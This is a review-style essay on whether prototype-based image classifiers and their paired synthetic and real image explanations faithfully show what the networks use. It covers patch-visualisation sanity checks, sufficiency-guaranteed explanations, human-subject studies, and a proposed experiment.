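ProtoPNet also draws a box around the matching part of each photograph. It finds this part by enlarging the 7-by-7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and keeping the area with the highest values. This assumes that each score in the map depends only on the corresponding part of the photograph. In a deep network, however, each score can depend on a much larger area, sometimes the whole photograph.

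In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the boxes by comparing enlargement with methods that trace a similarity score back through the network, including Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each method, they masked the pixels it ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. The score should fall quickly if the ranking is right.

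For ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, masking the pixels selected with the enlarged map had almost no effect on the score. For prototypes from bird photographs, an average of 98% of the score remained, compared with 77% after masking pixels selected with PRP. For a ProtoPNet based on ResNet50, 39% remained with the enlarged map and 31% with PRP. The photographs used for this ProtoPNet were cropped closely around the birds, so even an inaccurate box would usually contain part of the bird.

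Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often the highlighted pixels missed the bird almost entirely, which made a prototype seem to show background. This happened for 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes when the pixels were located by enlargement, but for only 0.5%, a single prototype, when they were located by PRP. The standard display would therefore have led people to think the network relied on branches and sky when it mostly relied on birds. In earlier work that they cite, imprecise boxes had the opposite effect and hid a real reliance on an irrelevant mark.

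PRP doesn't fully solve the problem either. Xu-Darme and colleagues had to mask around 7% of the image to remove about four fifths of ProtoTree's similarity score, so a small box leaves out some of what the network uses.

### The same top prototype and a different answer

The display can leave out too much even if the boxes are right and the prototypes mean what they seem to mean. A network may have 2,000 prototypes, while the display shows only the ten with the highest activations.

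Baniecki and Biecek exploited a related weakness. They retrained PIP-Net, used here to classify skin lesions, so that a small mark in a corner of the image would reverse its answer without noticeably changing its explanation. A doctor could then have seen nearly the same evidence for "benign" and "malignant". In the most successful version, the mark changed 91.0% of the predictions, while accuracy on ordinary images went from 87.6% to 87.5%.

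Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that two images can share an explanation even if nobody has tampered with the network. In their example, a classifier distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
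|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Logit for "emperor"** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Logit for "royal"** | | | **115** | **115** |

The most active prototype in both images is the royal's beak, with an activation of 8. A display that shows only this prototype gives both images the same explanation, although the network labels image 1 "royal" and image 2 "emperor". The explanation for image 1 is true, but the beak's activation alone is not enough to produce the label.

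### A condition that guarantees the prediction

Soria and colleagues propose abductive latent explanations to fill this gap. "Latent" refers to the embedding, and "abductive" means that the explanation must be sufficient for the prediction. An explanation E is a set of facts about an image's embedding, such as "the royal's beak has an activation of 8". It qualifies if

for every image x, if E is true of x, then the network gives x the class c

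where c is the network's prediction for the original image. If two images both satisfy E, they can't get different labels.

The simplest way to build such an explanation is to add prototypes one at a time, starting with the most active. After each addition, the software gives the omitted prototypes the activations that would most favour a rival class. These activations can't be negative, and they can't exceed the lowest one in the explanation, because the most active prototypes are added first. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the explanation is sufficient.

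For image 1, the explanation starts with the most active prototype, the royal's beak at 8, so the other four activations could be from 0 to 8. In the worst case, both emperor prototypes and the black back are at 8 and the crest is at 0. The logits would then be 216 for "emperor" and 120 for "royal", so the beak alone does not guarantee the answer "royal". The next most active prototype is the emperor's neck patch at 3, which limits the remaining three activations to between 0 and 3. The worst case is now 81 for "emperor" and 95 for "royal", so the beak and neck patch activations together guarantee the answer.

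One of the two prototypes is evidence for the wrong penguin species. The explanation must include it because the royal penguin's beak determines the classification only if the evidence for an emperor penguin is weak. Explanations that list only the features supporting a decision omit this opposing evidence, as does a paired explanation that shows only the predicted class.

Soria and colleagues also use the geometry of the embedding to get tighter limits. If a patch is 1 away from the royal's beak prototype, and that prototype is 5 away from the emperor's beak prototype, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the emperor's. The facts in this version are distances between individual patches and prototypes. After finding a sufficient set of facts, the software removes any that the set doesn't need to remain sufficient.

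### How long the guaranteed explanations are

Real networks need far more than two prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of several image collections and counted how many of the most active prototypes it took to guarantee a prediction:

| Images | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
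| Car models | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |

Every average except the one for digits is above the ten prototypes that a ProtoPNet display typically shows. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations for these networks are misleading. The averages don't quite establish this, because correct predictions for cars needed only 12.3 prototypes on average, and a fair number of them may have needed ten or fewer. The conclusion is much safer for birds, where the average is above 200.

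A list too short to meet the guarantee might still be enough for every realistic photograph. The guarantee has to cover every combination of activations within the limits, including ones that no photograph would produce, such as those for a bird that strongly resembles a hundred species at once. But nobody can prove from the list alone that it is enough, and Soria and colleagues had safety-critical uses in mind.

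In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. On the bird photographs, a newly trained ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, while ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, needed 67. TesNet, which uses cosine similarity, needed 58, and PIP-Net needed 18. PIP-Net's final weights are never negative and mostly zero, so few prototypes can help any given rival class. The four networks had similar accuracy, from 82.5% to 86.8%, so accuracy alone doesn't account for the long explanations. A patient viewer could look through 18 prototypes, although the number varied a lot between photographs.

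The length of an explanation may be useful even to someone who doesn't read the explanation itself. In the 2025 experiments, the geometric version needed 671 facts on average for a correctly classified bird. For a misclassified bird it needed 98,000, which is every possible combination of 2,000 prototypes and 49 positions. A display could use a high count to warn that the prediction is unreliable.

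These guarantees concern only the activations, not the pictures. A bird classifier with car prototypes could still have a valid guarantee that a particular set of headlights and doors ensures the answer "least auklet". A guarantee also would not reveal that a high activation came from JPEG compression.

The same reasoning could give an ordinary classifier's paired explanation a limited guarantee if the builder measures distance in the last layer before the logits. The margin between two classes is then a weighted sum of that layer's features, so it can't change by more than the distance between two images multiplied by the length of the vector of weight differences. If the prototype's margin for "espresso" over "cup" is 4 and that length is 2, any photograph less than 2 away from the prototype must also score higher for "espresso" than for "cup". The builder would have to repeat the calculation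 for the other 998 classes and use the smallest distance. Prototypes made by activation maximisation often lie far from every photograph, so for many of them the guarantee would probably cover no real images.

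## What viewers learn from synthetic and real images

The fourth premise is that viewers correctly interpret the similarities and differences between the two images. A pair can satisfy the first three premises and still fail if the viewer draws the wrong conclusion from it. Only experiments with people can test this premise. A path-similarity check can't, because it only compares activations. Researchers have run many experiments on synthetic images, prototypes and examples, but most don't measure whether viewers understand the classifier.

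### Predicting, judging and liking

A study can measure whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier's label, whether it helps them judge if that label is right, or whether they trust and like it. Suppose a classifier labels almost any cup with a handle "espresso", and a participant sees a new photograph of a cup of tea with a handle. The participant has to know about the handle to predict the label, but only needs to recognise tea to judge that the label is wrong. They could find the explanation convincing without knowing about the handle or recognising the tea.

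Prediction therefore bears most directly on faithfulness, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful. If the test photographs all show ordinary cups of espresso, people can predict the label by naming what they see. In Mertes and colleagues' study of ankle boots and sneakers, participants who saw alterfactuals predicted the classifier better but were no better at judging which features mattered. People might also predict poorly from a faithful explanation because they fail to notice the feature it shows, such as a speckle in the foam.

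### Synthetic images compared with photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well people could predict which images strongly activate a single channel in Inception V1. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either all photographs or all synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants had to choose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

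The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references they were close to chance, so the synthetic images helped a lot, but participants made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were highly confident much more often.

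A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references. With a single strongly activating image, which is closest to what a paired explanation shows, accuracy was about 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph. With the full set of eighteen, it was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs, so people evidently learned more from extra photographs than from extra synthetic images. Accuracy with the full synthetic set had been 82% in the first experiment, so the exact figures depend a good deal on who takes part, but photographs came out ahead both times. People with experience of neural networks did no better than lay participants, and channels that the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

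Borowski and colleagues used photographs as test images, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. They argue that people mainly want to understand how a network behaves on natural images. The same reasoning applies to paired explanations, since the picture being explained is also a real one.

However, the experiment doesn't test the paired format. It used the photographs that activated the channel most, whereas a paired explanation shows the photograph that most resembles the prototype. In the earlier worked example, that was photograph A, whose logit was only about a quarter of the prototype's. The result supports showing people photographs to which the classifier responds strongly, but gives no reason to expect the same benefit from a photograph that merely looks like the prototype. Borowski and colleagues also had no condition that combined synthetic and real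 references, and listed this as future work.

### Showing both kinds at once

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues did combine synthetic and real images in a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more, so they needed to work out which part of the photograph mattered.

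Five groups of 50 people did the task with different references:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, four synthetic images with five photographs, or nine photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |

The mixed set did no better than either kind alone. This also counts against the argument in *Feature Visualization* that synthetic images separate causes from things that merely occur with them, because a task about causes should have favoured synthetic images. None of the references helped much. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63% without any references.

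The experiment could have missed a small benefit from mixing, since the averages are uncertain by as much as five points either way. The mixed set also replaced four of the nine photographs with synthetic images instead of adding synthetic images to all nine. As before, the photographs were the most strongly activating ones, and the task concerned single channels, not class decisions. The experiment is still the closest published test of whether the two kinds of picture complement each other, and its results show no sign that they do.

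Newer networks don't seem to make the task easier. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original two-choice task with nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did for every network, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, although that network's synthetic images helped more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Synthetic images tended to help less when the network was more accurate on ImageNet.

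Participants scored about 80% with photographs as references, but their accuracy fell sharply when the two test photographs activated the unit less extremely. People who want an explanation usually have an ordinary photograph, not one of the most extreme in ImageNet, so the high scores in these studies are closer to an upper limit than to what viewers would achieve in practice.

### Typical examples and close examples from other classes

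People can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict it. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a program tries to recognise it. When the program failed, some users saw typical drawings of the object they had meant to draw, while others saw the most similar drawings from other classes.

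Users who saw typical drawings felt that they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Seeing similar drawings from other classes did not always improve users' opinion of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest this was because these drawings sometimes exposed the system's limitations and surprised users.

If so, the less popular explanation may have been the more informative one. When a program doesn't recognise somebody's drawing of an espresso cup, an explanation showing a row of tidy cups suggests that the drawing was poor, while one showing nearly identical buckets suggests that the program can't tell cups from buckets. A class prototype and its nearest photograph are much closer to the tidy cups, so a survey of how well people feel they understand the classifier would probably overstate how well the paired format explains it. The study didn't test whether either group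 could predict what the program would recognise next.

### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. It covered two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with 50 participants in each study. The main comparison used photographs of birds without the species names, so that people had to rely on the explanation.

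In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four species and picked the one they thought was right. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time in this second task. The last column below covers only photographs that the classifier identified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked from four |
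|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every explanation method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. But they had no comparison group without explanations, because without species names such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Participants who assumed that computers are usually right would also have believed many wrong predictions. So although the explanations didn't prevent these errors, we can't conclude that they caused them.

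ProtoPNet did comparatively well. People believed its correct predictions more often than its wrong ones by about 20 percentage points, the largest gap of the four methods. ProtoTree's gap was only 3 points. Borycki and colleagues later found a similar weakness with EPIC.

*HIVE* also tested the fourth premise more directly by asking participants how similar the matched patches looked. Both networks classify images by comparing patches, but participants' ratings had little relation to the networks' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For ProtoPNet, the researchers found no significant relationship.

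Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, trained a ProtoPNet on 30 ImageNet classes that classified 97.0% of the test photographs correctly. One of its prototypes appeared to show the skis of a snowmobile, but in new photographs it matched wheels, tracks and even the whole vehicle. A viewer who concluded that the network looks for skis would have been wrong, despite the network's high accuracy. Participants in their user study did not find many of the prototypes useful.

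Still, people liked having explanations. Participants in *HIVE* said they would give up a classifier with explanations for one without them only if the replacement were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. After the task, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 on average, which fell to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done. Several said they had expected a better score, and nobody said they had expected a worse one.

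*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* has people rate vague qualities on too fine a scale, hides the activation values and sorts the prototypes by class, which many prototype networks don't do. These are fair objections to using *HIVE* to judge ProtoPNet. But Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because pilot studies suggested that the full versions would overwhelm people. A paired explanation is even simpler, with two pictures and no activation values, so the conditions that may have disadvantaged ProtoPNet are normal for it.

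*HIVE* also included a prediction task, for the heat-map methods only, in which participants had to say which of the four species the classifier had chosen. With Grad-CAM, they identified the classifier's choice 69.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. Ma and colleagues later gave people a similar task with prototypes and two classes instead of four. Participants who saw one patch per prototype barely beat chance.

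### Nearest photographs with and without marked patches

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, included a group without explanations. About 60 people per group saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Half of the labels were wrong. One group saw nothing else. A second group used a classifier that chooses a label by finding the most similar training photographs, and saw up to five of them. A third group used a classifier that also compares small patches of the photographs, and saw the matching patches marked with boxes.

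The results for birds were:

| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Nearest photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Nearest photographs with marked patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

The 96.3% follows from the other two figures in its row. People who saw the nearest photographs accepted more labels, both correct and incorrect, so their gains on the correct labels were about as large as their losses on the incorrect ones. Marked patches made people more sceptical, so they caught many more mistakes but also rejected more correct labels.

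Nguyen and colleagues suggest a reason that also applies to paired explanations. A search for similar photographs returns ones that look like the query whether or not the label is right, so they nearly always look like good evidence. In one case, the classifiers mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw only the nearest photographs accepted the wrong label, and all three who saw marked patches rejected it. These groups are too small to test the suggestion, so the case only illustrates it.

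The three groups saw different photographs, labels and confidence scores, because each had its own classifier. This makes it hard to know how much of the difference came from the explanations. A cleaner comparison kept the classifiers and pictures the same but hid the boxes. On birds, the boxes raised accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7% with one method and from 64.1% to 67.6% with another. On ImageNet, they made no significant difference.

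People with no explanation were most accurate on ImageNet, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for those who saw the nearest photographs. Most people can recognise a parachute or a toaster without help, so an explanation adds little and can distract them. Everybody also saw sample photographs of the predicted class before each decision, three for ImageNet and six for birds, so even the group without an explanation had some typical real images to compare with the photograph they were judging.

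Other studies are more favourable to examples. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which nearest photographs helped people compared with no explanation, when everybody judged the same classifier. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that examples led to better decisions than feature-based explanations, which made people rely on the AI too much. With examples, people and AI together did better than either did alone. Examples can evidently improve decisions, but that may be because they help people recognise what is in the picture, which doesn't require understanding the classifier.

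### Highlighting part of an example

*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* also tested whether marking part of an example changes what people think of a label. Its 163 participants rated how correct the classifier's labels were, from 1 to 5. Of the 32 labels, 24 were wrong. Each wrong label came with an example from the training data, and for half of these labels, boxes marked the most influential part of the photograph and the matching part of the example.

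The paper reports that highlighting changed people's ratings and that examples alone did not. The experiment can't support the claim about examples, because nobody rated the wrong labels without one. The evidence that highlighting changed ratings is weak. One reported difference is between two sets of images that both had boxes (average ratings of 1.93 and 1.77), so it may reflect the images themselves. The other comes from dividing the images after the fact into clear mistakes and ambiguous ones. For the four ambiguous images in one set, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The reported p-value of 0.036 is from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

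One ambiguous photograph illustrates the direction of the effect. It showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier had labelled "lemon". The box drew attention to the lemon, and the paper argues that people then reasonably found the label less wrong. They may have learned something true about the classifier, but if they had been scored on spotting mistakes, their answers would have counted against the explanation. This is one reason that judging whether a label is correct is a poor substitute for predicting the classifier's output.

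### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies still measure how convincing explanations look. For ProDG, Borycki and colleagues had participants rate how similar each generated prototype looked to the photograph and how coherent the prototypes were. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), participants saw heart traces beside prototypes and said whether each match was convincing. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, a radiologist rated the prototypes in a ProtoPNet trained to tell benign from malignant cases, and found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable but only 50% of the benign ones.

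If a radiologist rates half of the benign prototypes as too generic, something is probably wrong with the network or its display. But a good rating could mean either that the network uses sensible features or that the prototypes merely look medical.

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) confirmed in a user study that their method's visual concepts are more consistent across images than language-based concepts. But a viewer could find a concept such as a handle consistent and still not know whether it affects the classifier's label.

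*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring prediction. In its test with two groups of 25 people, prototypes of a program that drives a simulated racing car helped participants anticipate when the program would fail, in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. They did not make participants more confident overall, so a survey of confidence alone would have missed the benefit. The prototypes were situations from the program's own driving, not generated pictures of a class. The result therefore shows that people can learn to predict a system from well-chosen examples, but not that a paired explanation would teach them to.

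### An experiment on the pair itself

No published study seems to have compared a paired explanation with each of its halves. The existing experiments suggest how to do it. The researcher would show one of four displays to each participant:

1. the generated prototype alone;
2. its nearest real image alone;
3. both together;
4. the prototype beside a mismatched photograph, chosen at random from the same class.

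The mismatched photograph should come from the same class, because participants would quickly learn to ignore one from a different class, such as a tractor beside an espresso. A fifth group would see only the class names. Without this group, a researcher could easily attribute correct answers to the pictures when they came from what people already knew. In the experiment with covered photographs, people with no references still scored 60%.

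In each question, viewers would see two new photographs and choose the one that the classifier favours more strongly as "espresso" over "cup". The correct answer is the photograph with the higher value of the "espresso" logit minus the "cup" logit, even if the classifier mislabels it. Every group should see the same photographs from the same classifier, because differences in both made the results for birds hard to interpret. Most of the photographs should be ordinary ones, because success with extreme images is weak evidence of success in everyday use.

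The choice of questions matters most. If the classifier relies on handles, pairing an espresso in a handled cup with an empty glass makes the question too easy. If the classifier gives tea in a handled cup a larger margin than espresso in a plain glass, pairing those two is more useful, because most people would choose the espresso unless the explanation had taught them about the handle. The researcher should report the results for these surprising questions separately, and use perhaps 20 classes so that the results don't depend on one odd prototype.

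Suppose the groups scored as follows on the surprising questions:

| Display | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Class names only | 38% |
| Prototype alone | 52% |
| Nearest real image alone | 47% |
| Both | 58% |
| Prototype with mismatched photograph | 57% |

The pair would then be better than either image alone, but almost any photograph of an espresso would work as well as the nearest one, so the search would have added almost nothing. If the mismatched group had scored 50% instead, the match itself would probably have helped. If the group with the pair had scored below 38%, the pair would have misled them, even if they had rated it highly.

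The study wouldn't have to be very large. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups with 80% power takes about

2 × (2.8 × 10 / 5)² ≈ 63

people per group, or 315 in total. Here 2.8 is the standard multiplier for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 390 people per group, so a study of the smaller size could not rule out a slight benefit from the matched photograph.

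Participants should also rate their confidence in each answer and, at the end, name the features they think the classifier uses. If the pair raised confidence but not accuracy, it would be plausible but uninformative. The named features would help identify participants who predict well for the wrong reason. For example, a participant might choose cups seen from the side and be right only because handles are easier to see from that angle. To test this, the researcher could remove the handles from those photographs and see whether the margins fall.
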